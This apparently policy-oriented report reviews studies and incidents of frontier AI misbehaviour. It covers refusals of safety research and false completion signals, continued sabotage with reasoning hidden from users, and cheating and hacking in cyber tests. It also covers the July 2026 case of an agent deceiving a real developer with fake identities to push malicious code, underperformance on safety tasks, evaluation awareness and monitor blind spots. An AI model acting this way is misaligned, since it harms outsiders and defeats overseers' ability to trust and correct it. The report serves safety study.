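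AISI's staff saw the same behaviour in their own work. Sonnet 4.5 refused to help format text because the text described the study's scenarios. In another project, it agreed to help only after a researcher wrote a list of questions and answers explaining why the research was important, and Opus 4.5 refused even then.

An open refusal is much less dangerous than sabotage because researchers know that the work hasn't been done. But these models objected most to research that would reduce a model's autonomy, and a company might urgently need that research if its models became hard to control. Refusals were also less obvious when the models worked alone. Both models often used the tool that marks a task as complete without attempting the task, so a company that checked only for the completion signal would have counted those tasks as finished.

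AISI then expanded the study to 297 scenarios and tested four newer Claude models. *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research*, published in April 2026, again reported no spontaneous sabotage. Refusals had almost disappeared in the two newest models, Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.7.

The expanded study also included a harsher test. AISI used another model to produce records of sabotage in progress, cut them off at various points, and presented them to the tested model as its own earlier work. A well-behaved model would point out the problem and correct it. Mythos Preview actively continued the sabotage in 7 percent of cases, Sonnet 4.6 in 4 percent, Opus 4.6 in 3 percent, and Opus 4.7 in none.

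Mythos Preview also hid its reasoning from the user more often than Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 did. When the earlier record included reasoning about sabotage and the model continued it, its private reasoning differed from the account it gave the user in 65 percent of cases, compared with 5 to 8 percent for the other two models. AISI doesn't know why the rate was higher for Mythos Preview.

These figures are weaker evidence about loss of control than the absence of spontaneous sabotage, because a model rarely starts work with sabotage already under way. That could happen, though, in a company where several models hand work to one another, and one misbehaving model would be more dangerous there if the next tended to continue what it had started.

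The two rounds covered seven Claude models but only one OpenAI model, GPT-5, whose full reasoning AISI could not read. They are also weak evidence about later models. In November 2026, OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra had quietly underperformed on safety research tasks and that the company's monitors had mostly missed it, according to *OpenAI Finds GPT-6 Astra Quietly Holding Back on Internal Red-Teaming, Exploit Tasks* (Kovacs, 2026).

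### Cheating in cyber tests

AISI's cyber capability tests weren't designed to tempt models into misbehaving, and AISI didn't prompt any of the models to cheat, so the cheating it found is harder to dismiss as a product of the scenario. In these tests, a model has to find a hidden string of letters and numbers by hacking into a simulated system within set limits. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, which AISI published in July 2026, counts a model as cheating if it goes outside those limits or breaks an explicit rule to reach the goal by a shortcut.

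AISI used a language model to search the records for cheating. It refined this monitor several times to reduce false alarms, and checked it against examples that people had found by hand. The monitor can still miss cases, so the true rates may be higher. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, gives the results for 475 runs of each model:

| Model | Runs with attempted cheating |
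|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

The highest figure represents 67 runs, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. The average across the five models is 11 percent.

The models searched the internet for solutions, probed the test software for the answer, or attacked systems that were not the target. In the most striking case, AISI had set up a test wrongly, which made it impossible to solve. The model tried so persistently to cheat that it ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's testing systems. This set off a security alert but did no damage, though AISI said the attempt could have succeeded against less secure systems.

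AISI also asked the models afterwards whether they had done anything suspicious or prohibited. The models did not consistently admit to it, and they described their actions as wrong less than half the time. When a model did admit to the action, it often said that the rules allowed it. AISI accepts that some of these answers may reflect a misunderstanding.

Reading the models' written reasoning, or chain of thought, was not a reliable way to detect cheating either. Often the reasoning didn't mention it. Opus 4.7 decides how much reasoning to write, and it rarely wrote any for the cheating action. In other cases a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then went ahead. A monitor that reads only the reasoning would miss many of these attempts, so monitors have to examine the actions as well.

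AISI found no clear link between a model's capability and how often it cheated, and concluded that the details of training, including alignment training, matter a great deal. This is encouraging because it suggests developers can reduce cheating without making models less useful. But even at a constant rate, cheating can become more dangerous, since a more capable model may find shortcuts that do more damage or are harder to detect.

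The rates are relevant to loss of control because they are evidence that frontier models break limits on their own initiative while pursuing a task somebody gave them. They are poor evidence of how often this happens in other work, because a model that is already hacking has more opportunities to break limits than one drafting a letter, and the limits may be harder to see.

### GPT-6 Astra in simulated attacks

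In its third study, AISI looked for a more serious kind of unsanctioned action. Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, AISI used simulated cyber tests to see whether the model would launch supply-chain attacks on people who had nothing to do with the task. These attacks reach a target by tampering with software the target relies on. AISI simulated every action with Petri and switched off the classifiers OpenAI uses to block dangerous cyber activity.

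AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reported that Astra carried out such attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5, sometimes deceiving developers with fake identities. Constantin's *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* (2026) gives the overall rate in its title.

In October, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reported a wider comparison of eight models across 100 simulated scenarios. Each scenario gave the model a permitted target and a summary of earlier, failed attempts to reach it. The researchers recorded how far the model went towards attacking an outsider, from investigating a possible victim to trying to deliver harmful code. The table shows how often each model reached the final stage.

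| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver harmful code to an outsider |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% |

The September and October figures for Astra differ by about three points, far less than the gap between Astra and the two earlier OpenAI models. The order of the models is hard to interpret because a model can reach the final stage only if it is capable of doing so. In the written reasoning of GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5, the main reason for stopping short was practical obstacles. For GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra and the newer Claude models, the reason was more often that the attack would be harmful or outside the task.

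GPT-5.5's rate of zero is therefore weak evidence of good behaviour. A more capable model with the same tendency to break rules might have gone further, and Järviniemi and colleagues think this may partly explain why the rate rose from GPT-5.5 to Sol and then to Astra. The comparison reflects both capability and propensity. An institute could separate the two by telling each model to carry out the attack in a simulation, to see whether it can, and then comparing how often each does so without being told to.

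The newer Claude models had much lower rates than Mythos 5, but they also suspected more often that they were in an alignment test. AISI could not tell how much of the improvement was real.

OpenAI assessed the same model more favourably. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes Astra as better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol and better at staying within its authorised scope. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 of OpenAI's own coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as Sol.

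Both results could be right, because OpenAI's simulation used everyday software tasks, while AISI's used hacking challenges that had already gone badly. A model may behave better than its predecessor on most tasks and much worse on one demanding kind. The fall in flags may also overstate the improvement, since OpenAI found that Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in its written reasoning, which would make misbehaviour harder for a monitor to spot. A government that relied on either result alone would get a misleading impression of the model.

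### Comparable tests by other governments

Other governments have published much less evidence of this kind. AISI doesn't present any of its joint tests with other institutes as an alignment evaluation. The closest is the 2025 exercise on agents, which covered leaks of sensitive information. Other institutes may have run alignment tests without AISI.

Most of the findings that can be compared with AISI's therefore come from companies and independent testers. In October, Anthropic published its own analysis of Mythos 5's behaviour, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), and AISI is sharing the records with METR for an independent review. AISI has also released the code and records from *Propensity Inference*, so another government could repeat that study without building its own scenarios.

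### Why models overstep

Researchers agree that models sometimes break limits in these tests, but they disagree about why. A model might have a harmful goal of its own, such as preserving itself. It might have learned to take shortcuts because training rewarded them. It might have misread its instructions, or treated the people it was harming as part of a simulation. More than one of these explanations could be true.

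Why a model resists shutdown affects how a government should expect it to behave in other situations. If the model misread its instructions, clearer ones would largely fix the problem, but they would do little about a model that aims to avoid shutdown and would hide that aim. A single rate of resistance can't distinguish these cases. The resistance could also mean only that the testers, after enough adjustments, had found a scenario that pushes the model into strange behaviour of any kind. Testers can learn more by changing one feature of the scenario at a time and measuring how the rate changes.

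| Explanation | Prediction | Variation that would test it | What AISI has done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful goal | The model oversteps more when humans threaten it or when its action would succeed | Add or remove the threat; make the action effective or useless | Varied both, mostly in simulated office work |
| Learned shortcut | The model oversteps when honest methods fail, and finds excuses for doing so | Make the honest route easier; change what training rewards | Studied the excuses; has only indirect evidence about training |
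| Misread instruction | A clear rule stops it | State the rule outright | Tested in office scenarios and in simulated attacks |
| Belief that nothing is real | Evidence that the victim is real stops it | Add such evidence | Tested on seven models, but not conclusively on GPT-6 Astra |

*Propensity Inference* is the broadest test of whether models misbehave because they have a harmful goal. Järviniemi and colleagues ran 23 models in 11 simulated settings and collected more than 600,000 samples. In one setting, the model sorts a chief executive's messages and can suppress one that recommends discontinuing the AI. In another, it drafts emails for an employee and can fail to send one that opposes buying more computer chips.

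They varied 12 features of these settings independently. Six were strategic, meaning that they would matter to a model calculating how to get its way, such as a threat of replacement or the prospect of human review. The other six, such as the date or the amount of irrelevant text, would not matter in the same way. The team estimated the effect of each feature with a logistic regression:

P(unsanctioned action) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(b + c₁ + c₂ + … + c₁₂))

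Here b sets the starting rate for a given model and setting, and each c is the effect of one feature. The effects multiply the odds of an unsanctioned action. Doubling the odds raises a rate of 1 percent to about 2 percent, and one of 33 percent to 50 percent, so the method can compare the effects of features across settings where misbehaviour is rare and settings where it is common.

Strategic and non-strategic features explained the behaviour about equally well, and this did not change as models became more capable. The largest effects came from giving the model a goal, creating a conflict between its goals and those of humans, telling it not to misbehave, and telling it how independently to act. A threat to the model did not have one of the largest effects. In the sabotage study, too, models refused about as often when the research concerned a different model as when it concerned themselves.

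These results count against a strong, general drive for self-preservation in the models tested, but they don't rule out harmful goals. There was some evidence that more capable models respond more strongly to a conflict of goals, as expected under a threat model for loss of control, although this varied a lot between models. The division into strategic and non-strategic features is a judgement call, as the team acknowledges. A model can respond to a "strategic" feature without having any goal of its own if it pursues a goal from its instructions too single-mindedly.

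The July 2026 incident let AISI closely test two explanations, a misreading and a belief that nothing is real. In that incident, Mythos 5 attacked a real software developer while stating that the developer was simulated. In the investigation published in October, Järviniemi and colleagues condensed the record of that run into a summary ending just before the attack. They then made as many as 16 edits to the summary, each suggesting or stating that the developer was a real person with no part in the test, or that the model was on the real internet. They had the model continue from the edited summary with simulated tools. Separately, they asked the model about the developer and the limits of its task.

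After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. Yet it continued the attack in every run, even with all 16 edits. When the team added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

The edits changed what the model said when asked, but not what it did. That is hard to explain if the model attacked because it sincerely believed nobody was real. The direct order worked much better, stopping the model in 22 of 25 runs, so unclear instructions were probably part of the problem. They can't easily explain the three runs in which the model didn't stop. However, the order appeared in a summary of earlier work, where it contradicted other statements, and a model might give more weight to the same order from its user.

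Six of the seven models in this experiment, including Mythos 5, frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would cause real harm. The result depends on the wording of the question. When the team asked only whether the developer was real, just three models, all from Anthropic, showed a clear gap between what they said and what they did. There is also no way to verify that a model's answer to a separate question reflects what drove its behaviour during a long task.

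GPT-6 Astra's results are harder to interpret because in 89 percent of its runs in the 100 scenarios, it correctly stated in its reasoning that the results from its tools were fabricated. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 24 percent of runs, and each of the other models in less than 10 percent. AISI therefore left Astra out of its conclusions from the editing experiment. Astra might behave better if it thought that real people were at risk, and its 32 percent rate doesn't show whether it would.

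AISI still recommends treating such attacks as important evidence of an alignment failure. Astra's attacks were outside its instructions even if the environment was simulated. More importantly, Mythos 5 said that its victim was simulated when the victim was a real person. A model prone to this mistake is dangerous whether or not it would knowingly harm anyone, so believing it was in a simulation is a poor defence unless it can reliably tell simulations from reality.

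The best evidence that Mythos 5 was using a learned shortcut is the pattern of its mistakes. When asked whether the developer was real, it often gave reasons that didn't support its conclusion. For example, it inferred that the developer was an AI agent because the developer's project contained instructions for an AI coding assistant. Many human programmers use such assistants, so the instructions don't indicate whether the developer was a human or an AI.

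The team listed 15 kinds of invalid justification and counted how often models used them. Mythos 5 used them more than any other model, including less capable ones from Anthropic, so a lack of ability doesn't explain them. Random errors should sometimes have supported the conclusion that the developer was real, but every one favoured the answer that would let the model carry on with its task. Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that the motive is to complete the task, which a model could learn if its training rewarded completion too heavily.

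The cheating study fits the shortcut explanation, particularly the model that tried to break into AISI's systems when it faced an impossible test. But a single case can't show that failure causes overstepping, and all 100 scenarios in the simulation study started after failed attempts. If the explanation is right, the rate of overstepping should fall sharply when the same scenarios are run without those failures or with an easier legitimate route.

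The most direct test would be to train versions of one model with different rewards for finishing a task and compare how often each oversteps. An outside institute can't do this without a developer's help. AISI lacked information about how the models were trained, so it describes its evidence about the causes as relatively indirect.

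## Incidents during testing and use

AISI's studies of sabotage and supply-chain attacks used simulated victims, so they don't show whether a model would do the same to real people. An incident can show this for a particular behaviour. Governments can treat incidents much as doctors treat case reports of bad reactions to a new drug. A case report shows that a reaction is possible and may help explain its cause, but doctors can't tell how common the reaction is without knowing how many people took the drug.

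### The July 2026 incident at AISI

In late July 2026, UK AISI ran seven models a total of 122 times to compare a new cyber range with one it already used, according to its *Incident Report* of August 4. Each agent had to solve a hacking challenge, such as finding a protected piece of data inside a simulated network. The agents worked on virtual machines isolated from AISI's other systems. AISI had given them open internet access so that they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers. It had not specifically told them to use the internet only for downloading tools, or to avoid deceiving people.

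Between July 25 and 28, agents acted against real people and organisations in 10 of the 122 runs. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Claude Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. Most came from one long effort by a single Mythos 5 agent, so there were fewer than 19 separate incidents.

That agent first tried permitted methods, which failed, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). It then decided that its target got software from GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and picked a project there without properly checking whether it was connected to the target. The project's developer was real and had nothing to do with the test. The agent proposed a change containing malicious code and used fake identities to press the developer to accept it. After an outside programmer warned that the code was malicious, the agent called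 the problem an "honest mistake", pretended to fix it and tried to add the code again. The run ended only when the agent reached its token limit.

Some of the other actions were attempts to get strangers' AI assistants to follow hidden instructions. One agent also left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge. It explained how to reuse the accounts it had set up, and later agents found and used them.

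On the morning of July 28, AISI's security team noticed data leaving a test machine through a network that hides where traffic comes from. The activity had been going on for three days by then. The alert came from AISI's general security monitoring, because nobody had set up a monitor for the tests themselves. Within an hour of the alert, staff had stopped every run and isolated the machines. They then searched the records of all 122 runs with automated scans and expert review.

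AISI found no resulting real-world harm. In the threat model's terms, people did stop the agent, and some of the most important of them were strangers who acted carefully. The developer refused the code, and a member of the public who suspected it was malicious opened it only on an isolated system. But AISI admits that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, and that this depended on human vigilance.

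AISI's mistakes contributed. In some runs, the instructions prohibited access to the network needed for the intended solution, so agents had no permitted way to succeed. XenoSpectrum reports that Mythos 5 tried to attack the forbidden route in 7 of 10 runs with this error. An impossible task may push an agent towards drastic measures, but that can't be the whole explanation, because some agents acted against outsiders even when they had the instructions needed to solve the challenge properly.

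### What AISI learned by re-running the situation

In August, AISI could not yet say whether the agent had understood that it was dealing with real people. Simulated re-runs by Järviniemi and colleagues produced mixed evidence, since Mythos 5 often attacked even when, if asked, it said that this would harm a real person.

The investigation also suggests how the mistaken idea that the developer was simulated could persist through a long task. An agent that works for days produces more text than a model can take in at once, so it periodically replaces its record with a summary. In the original run, the summary used words such as "persona" and "sim" for real people and real parts of the internet. Any agent continuing from it would have read a guess as fact. Järviniemi and colleagues replaced those words with neutral ones before their experiments, and Mythos 5 still attacked, so the misleading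 words can't have been the only cause.

The team also interrupted Mythos 5 after each step to ask about the developer. The further it got into the task, the more often it answered that the developer was simulated, although the evidence did not support this. It argued, circularly, that the developer could not be a stranger because no responsible test designer would let an agent attack one. Recognizing that such an attack would be irresponsible should have made it stop. It also cited the date, 2026, as a sign that its surroundings were artificial, although Anthropic released the model in June 2026.

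Models often attacked without writing anything about the consequences. Depending on the model, they mentioned possible harm to real people in their reasoning in 11 to 57 percent of the runs in which they attacked. In 2,250 re-runs across ten models, the agent continued the attack, or prepared to, 42 percent of the time. When it did not, it typically did not undo the earlier actions against the developer either. Someone responding to a real incident would therefore have to find and undo the agent's work even if the agent had stopped by itself.

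Every re-run began from the most serious record of the incident, at the point where the agent was about to submit its malicious code, so these rates, including the 42 percent, can't be applied to hacking tests in general.

### Anthropic's analysis and the newer models

Anthropic examined the incident separately and published its results on the same day in October. It found that Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions in nine of its 43 runs. According to XenoSpectrum, the company judged the worst run about as serious as an earlier one in which Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public code library. The agent at AISI had strayed somewhat less from its task, because it had tried the permitted methods first.

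Anthropic also found that in six of the other eight runs, Mythos 5 repeatedly tried to guess the test computer's password. AISI had written in August that no agent tried to break out of its sandbox or attack its systems. Both statements could be true if the password protected only the machine inside the sandbox, but the difference still shows why a second review is useful.

Anthropic and AISI both found that newer Claude models behaved much better in simulations. Anthropic suggests that better alignment training may have contributed. Järviniemi and colleagues say they "cannot confidently attribute" the improvement to better alignment, because the newer models also suspect more often that they are in an alignment test. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about the reason, but they differ less than that suggests. Training may well have helped, though nobody has shown by how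 much.

AISI has good reason to be cautious, since Mythos 5 raised the possibility that it was in an alignment test in only 2 percent of its simulated runs. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to know how much suspecting a test changes a model's behaviour. The LessWrong writer cheema (2026) complains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic's documentation for its latest model, Mythos 5.2, gives little or no estimate of this.

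The improvement also varies widely between tests. In AISI's 100 simulated scenarios, attempts to deliver harmful code almost disappeared between Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1. In Anthropic's simulations, severely harmful actions fell from roughly 80 percent of runs to about 30 percent, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. In AISI's re-runs of the July incident, Mythos 5.1 was among the models that frequently continued the attack.

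One possible reason is that the model takes over at different points. In the 100 scenarios, it has failed at its task but has not yet attacked anyone, while in the re-runs it inherits an attack that is nearly ready. XenoSpectrum similarly writes that early recognition of harm made attacks less common, but that models almost never stopped once they had begun. Newer models may have become much better at not starting an attack without becoming as good at abandoning one, and both abilities matter for preventing loss of control.

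The incidents have already changed one formal assessment. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low rather than very low", citing greater uncertainty after the recent disclosures. This is a sensible use of case reports, because the incidents gave Anthropic reason to be less sure of its earlier assessment even though they didn't show how often its models would do serious harm.

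### OpenAI's models and Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents reached the internet without being given access, whereas AISI had deliberately connected its agents. According to Paubox's *ai safety institute discloses cases of models acting without authorization* (2026), OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model on a hacking benchmark called ExploitGym, in an isolated environment with some safeguards reduced. The models got onto the internet, identified Hugging Face as a likely source of information about the benchmark, and broke into its systems. OpenAI disclosed the incident on July 21, a week before AISI discovered its own.

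This second case is worse in some ways, because the isolation failed and the attack on outsiders succeeded. The AISI case is better evidence of sustained deception of real people. In both cases, the agents seem to have been trying to complete their assigned tasks, and neither case is good evidence that a model wanted to survive or escape human control. But an agent that breaks into another company's systems to do well on a test has already gone beyond the limits its operators set.

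Järviniemi and colleagues cite similar incidents with models from Meta and Google, and Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. In all four, Claude had been told in its instructions that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet. Claude's actions were therefore more excusable than those of Mythos 5 at AISI, where nobody had told the model that the developer was simulated.

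The behaviour is hard to attribute to one flawed model or one badly designed test, because the cases come from several companies. However, nearly all the well-documented cases come from hacking tests.

### Whether hacking tests reveal anything about ordinary use

The law firm Lowenstein Sandler notes that none of the three disclosures by OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI involved ordinary commercial deployment. The tests had weaker safeguards or more permissive conditions than customers normally get. AISI makes the same point about its own incident, and said in August that there was no clear sign of similar activity outside testing.

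This is convincing as an argument about frequency. A model told to hack, with its filters off and sometimes no permitted way to succeed, has far more reason and opportunity to overstep than one that sorts invoices. Multiplying AISI's rate by the number of Claude users would therefore not give a sensible estimate of how often Claude oversteps in ordinary use.

But the permissive conditions don't fully explain why the agents broke their limits. Turning off a classifier removes a barrier to an attack but doesn't permit one, and in the misconfigured runs, Mythos 5 attacked a network that its instructions had expressly ruled out. Some real work also resembles these tests more closely than customer use does. AISI warns that harm may come from agents in internal research or other settings with privileged access, where developers use their most capable models first.

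The mistaken belief that everything is simulated could also matter outside tests. Järviniemi and colleagues cite an OpenAI figure that a model showed awareness of being in a simulation in 0.76 percent of cases during the company's internal use. Most of those cases may be harmless, but they show that the idea can occur to a model during real work, where acting on it could hurt someone.

At least one case has also been reported from everyday life. According to media reports cited in Inside AI Policy's *Harvard’s Schneier Praises UK AISI’s Evaluation of Frontier AI’s Cyber Capabilities* (2026), an agent in Australia that was asked to reserve a place in an early morning gym class hacked the gym's system and removed another person's booking. The user had not intended this. The security expert Bruce Schneier said that "we're seeing a lot more of this kind of genie-like behavior". On the scale proposed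 by Stix and colleagues, the case is a deviation, with small and easily contained harm. It is much weaker evidence than AISI's records, but it counts against the claim that agents overstep only in tests.

### What a rate would require

An incident rate is the number of incidents divided by the number of runs in which one could have happened. AISI's case is unusual because both numbers are public.

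| Model | Runs | Runs with actions against outsiders | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models together | 44 | 0 | 0% |

Even these rates are imprecise. Mythos 5 overstepped in nine of 43 runs, which gives a 95 percent confidence interval of about 11 to 35 percent. The five other models averaged about nine runs each. A model that never oversteps in nine runs could still have a true rate as high as 28 percent, which is higher than the observed rate for Mythos 5.

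The table therefore can't show that all five are safer. The real uncertainty is also larger than calculated, because the calculations assume that the runs were independent, but some agents used accounts that earlier agents had left behind.

The incident rate can change greatly depending on which runs are counted. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 records in which it believed Claude could have had internet access, and found three incidents. It later found a fourth in records that the scan had missed, and widened the search to 481 million records of many kinds. An automated filter picked out 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed them.

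| Records counted | Incidents | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| 141,000 tests with possible internet access | 3 | 1 in 47,000 |
| 9.2 million records with signs of internet access | 4 | 1 in 2.3 million |
| 481 million records of many kinds | 4 | 1 in 120 million |

All three rates are arithmetically correct. The last is the most reassuring but the least useful, because it includes a huge number of records in which Claude probably had no chance to reach anyone. A government comparing two companies would have to check that both counted the same kind of run.

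A measured incident rate also depends on how many incidents people find. Anthropic did not find its fourth incident, from January, until August, when it was gathering records for METR. AISI has searched about 40,000 old test records for behaviour it had missed, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

Two searches of the same records can give a rough idea of how much both have missed. Ecologists use this method to estimate animal populations:

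estimated total = (found by first search × found by second search) ÷ found by both

Anthropic's first scan found three serious incidents, and its wider search found four, including the same three. The estimated total is 3 × 4 ÷ 3, or four, which suggests that the searches missed none. But the formula works only if the searches miss incidents independently. Both searches relied on AI to read the records, so a model that gave plausible excuses for its actions could have fooled both. Anthropic found that its usual monitor would probably have missed one of the incidents for that reason.

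Detection may also be getting worse. In December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported AISI's tests of the properties that allow monitors to catch an agent's misbehaviour. Many of these properties are weakening, some faster than AISI expected. If that continues, a fall in the number of known incidents could mean either that models are behaving better or that monitors are catching less misbehaviour.

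**Reporting them.** Companies also have to tell someone what they find. The number of reports a government receives is

reports = runs × true rate × share detected × share reported

Suppose companies report 12 incidents from a million runs. If they detect 60 percent of incidents and report half of those, there were 40 incidents, or one in 25,000 runs. If they detect 20 percent and report a quarter of those, there were 240, or about one in 4,200. The government receives the same 12 reports in either case. A duty to report would bring the share of detected incidents that companies report closer to 100 percent, and audits of the monitors would help estimate the share detected.

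### Reporting duties

Some laws require AI developers to report incidents, but they mostly cover harm that has already happened. Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU AI Office without undue delay. The Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to harm such as a death, serious damage to property, or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. California's SB-53 gives frontier developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state. Loss of control of a model counts if it causes death or injury, and so do some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls.

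The AISI incident would not clearly have triggered either duty, because it injured nobody and a government institute was running the test. Near misses are the most useful data for estimating the risk, because they are more common than disasters and reveal the same weaknesses. A law that requires reports only after harm occurs yields the fewest reports while there is still time to act on them. Even if every incident is reported, governments can't calculate an incident rate unless companies also disclose the total number of runs.

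Britain is further behind, as the government has only promised to look at how to report near misses. In October, UK AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) said that the institute was "not seeking to mandate requirements" for developers and would rather help the industry develop standards. Voluntary disclosure worked fairly well in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI all published embarrassing findings within about two weeks, but nobody can tell how many other organisations had findings they didn't disclose.

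### How the incident changed AISI's testing

Before resuming most of its paused tests in October, AISI changed its security measures with help from the National Cyber Security Centre. Internet access used to be standard in its cyber tests, but staff now have to justify it each time. Finer network controls also limit what an agent can reach. New monitoring tracks tests as they run and can flag or block an action outside the limits, so AISI no longer relies on a general security alert days later. Test designers have to assume that a capable model may exceed its instructions, and limit in advance what it could do. They also check that each task has a permitted solution. In its August report, AISI conceded that it had once judged the risk of open internet access acceptable and had not revisited that judgement quickly enough as models improved.

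The incident also affected AISI's relationship with developers. Anthropic paused some external cyber tests while it tightened its own security, and AISI did not get to test Mythos 5.1 before its release, eWeek reports. Cavanaugh and Camilleri think AISI's whole way of working, which depends on early access to new models, is under threat. When an institute discloses its failures, others can learn from them, but companies may also have a reason to withhold their models.

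The new controls also weaken the evidence that AISI gets from testing. An agent with restricted internet access may do worse on a hacking test than a real attacker would, so AISI has to keep its tests realistic enough to avoid underestimating what models can do. The controls should also make incidents like July's rarer, however the models behave. If AISI has no such incident in 2027, that will be good evidence that its containment works but weak evidence that the models have improved. To learn how the models' behaviour has changed, AISI would have to count the attempts that its monitors block.

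## Models that recognise tests or underperform on purpose

The newer Claude models behave better in AISI's simulations, but they also suspect more often that they are being tested. This suspicion, whether right or wrong, is called evaluation awareness. If a model keeps to its limits more carefully when it suspects a test, an alignment evaluation will understate how often it oversteps them in ordinary use.

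A model might also underperform on purpose in capability tests, which researchers call sandbagging. A dangerous model could then score below a capability threshold. Sandbagging and test recognition can occur together, since a model that hides an ability only from its testers has to recognise the test first. But a model can also recognise a test without changing its behaviour, or sandbag just because its prompt tells it to.

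Apollo Research (2026) describes evaluation awareness as a by-product of a model's general ability to reason about its own circumstances, which training develops because it helps the model pursue goals. If that is right, developers will find it hard to remove evaluation awareness without making their models less useful.

### How often models notice a test

Testers usually start by reading the model's written reasoning. *Where we are on evaluation awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned it might be in a test during 10 to 15 percent of behavioural audits, compared with 1 to 3 percent for earlier models. The latest government figure comes from one of AISI's pre-release tests, where Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96 percent of runs, according to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a report by the Chinese news site iFeng on AISI's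 December findings.

The figures come from different tests, so they don't form a trend line, although the direction is clear enough. The 96 percent covers every run in which the model raised the question, including any in which it decided the task was real. Järviniemi and colleagues studied a related suspicion, that the internet services a model was using were simulated. They counted the runs in which a model raised this possibility separately from those in which it accepted it as a working premise, and found the second kind less common.

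Another method is to ask the model afterwards what the test was for. In AISI's 100 simulated hacking scenarios, Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2 percent of runs, but it identified an alignment test in 45 percent when researchers asked it an open-ended question afterwards. It may have recognised some of the tests without writing this down, or the question may have led it to work out something it had not considered during the task. The 45 percent figure is therefore closer to a measure of how often the model can recognise a test than of how often it does so while working. The result is still a concern for later models, because a model no more capable than Mythos 5 could spot nearly half of these tests if it routinely asked itself the same question.

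Testers with enough access can also check a model's internal activity, the numbers it computes while producing text, for signs that it recognises a test. Anthropic does this in its own audits. According to cheema, an investigator with tools for interpreting the internal activity reviews each record, and a judge model scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the evidence links the model's awareness of a test to a concrete choice it made. Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43 percent of records, compared with 36 percent for Opus 5.5, 35 percent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 percent for Opus 5.

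This method can detect a model's awareness of being tested even when the model never writes about it. That may become more important because some models also take into account that someone may be reading their reasoning. iFeng reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluator was reading its chain of thought, and that OpenAI's agents wrote noticeably less reasoning after being told that a monitor was watching.

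### Whether noticing a test changes what a model does

A model may tell the user that it suspects a test and then do exactly what it would have done anyway. Anthropic's 43 percent figure is meant to count only cases where awareness shaped a choice, but it doesn't show whether awareness made the choice better or worse, or by how much. Without this information, cheema complains, nobody can tell how far to discount the company's alignment results.

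Comparing the runs in which a model suspected a test with the runs in which it didn't can be a misleading way to measure how suspicion affects behaviour. Suppose half of the scenarios in a test are crude and half are subtle, and that within each kind suspicion makes no difference to behaviour. In the crude scenarios, the model suspects a test 80 percent of the time and misbehaves 2 percent of the time. In the subtle ones, it suspects a test 20 percent of the time and misbehaves 10 percent of the time. When the testers pool the results, the model misbehaves in 3.6 percent of the runs with suspicion and 8.4 percent of those without it. Suspicion appears to cut misbehaviour by more than half, but the difference arises because the crude scenarios both arouse more suspicion and offer less temptation.

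A better experiment changes only what the model believes about the test. peralice (2026) tried this in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, using a honeypot, a task built to tempt a model into cheating. In half of the comparison, the prompt began with an extra line: "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour."

| Model | Cheating without the line | Cheating with the line |
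|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

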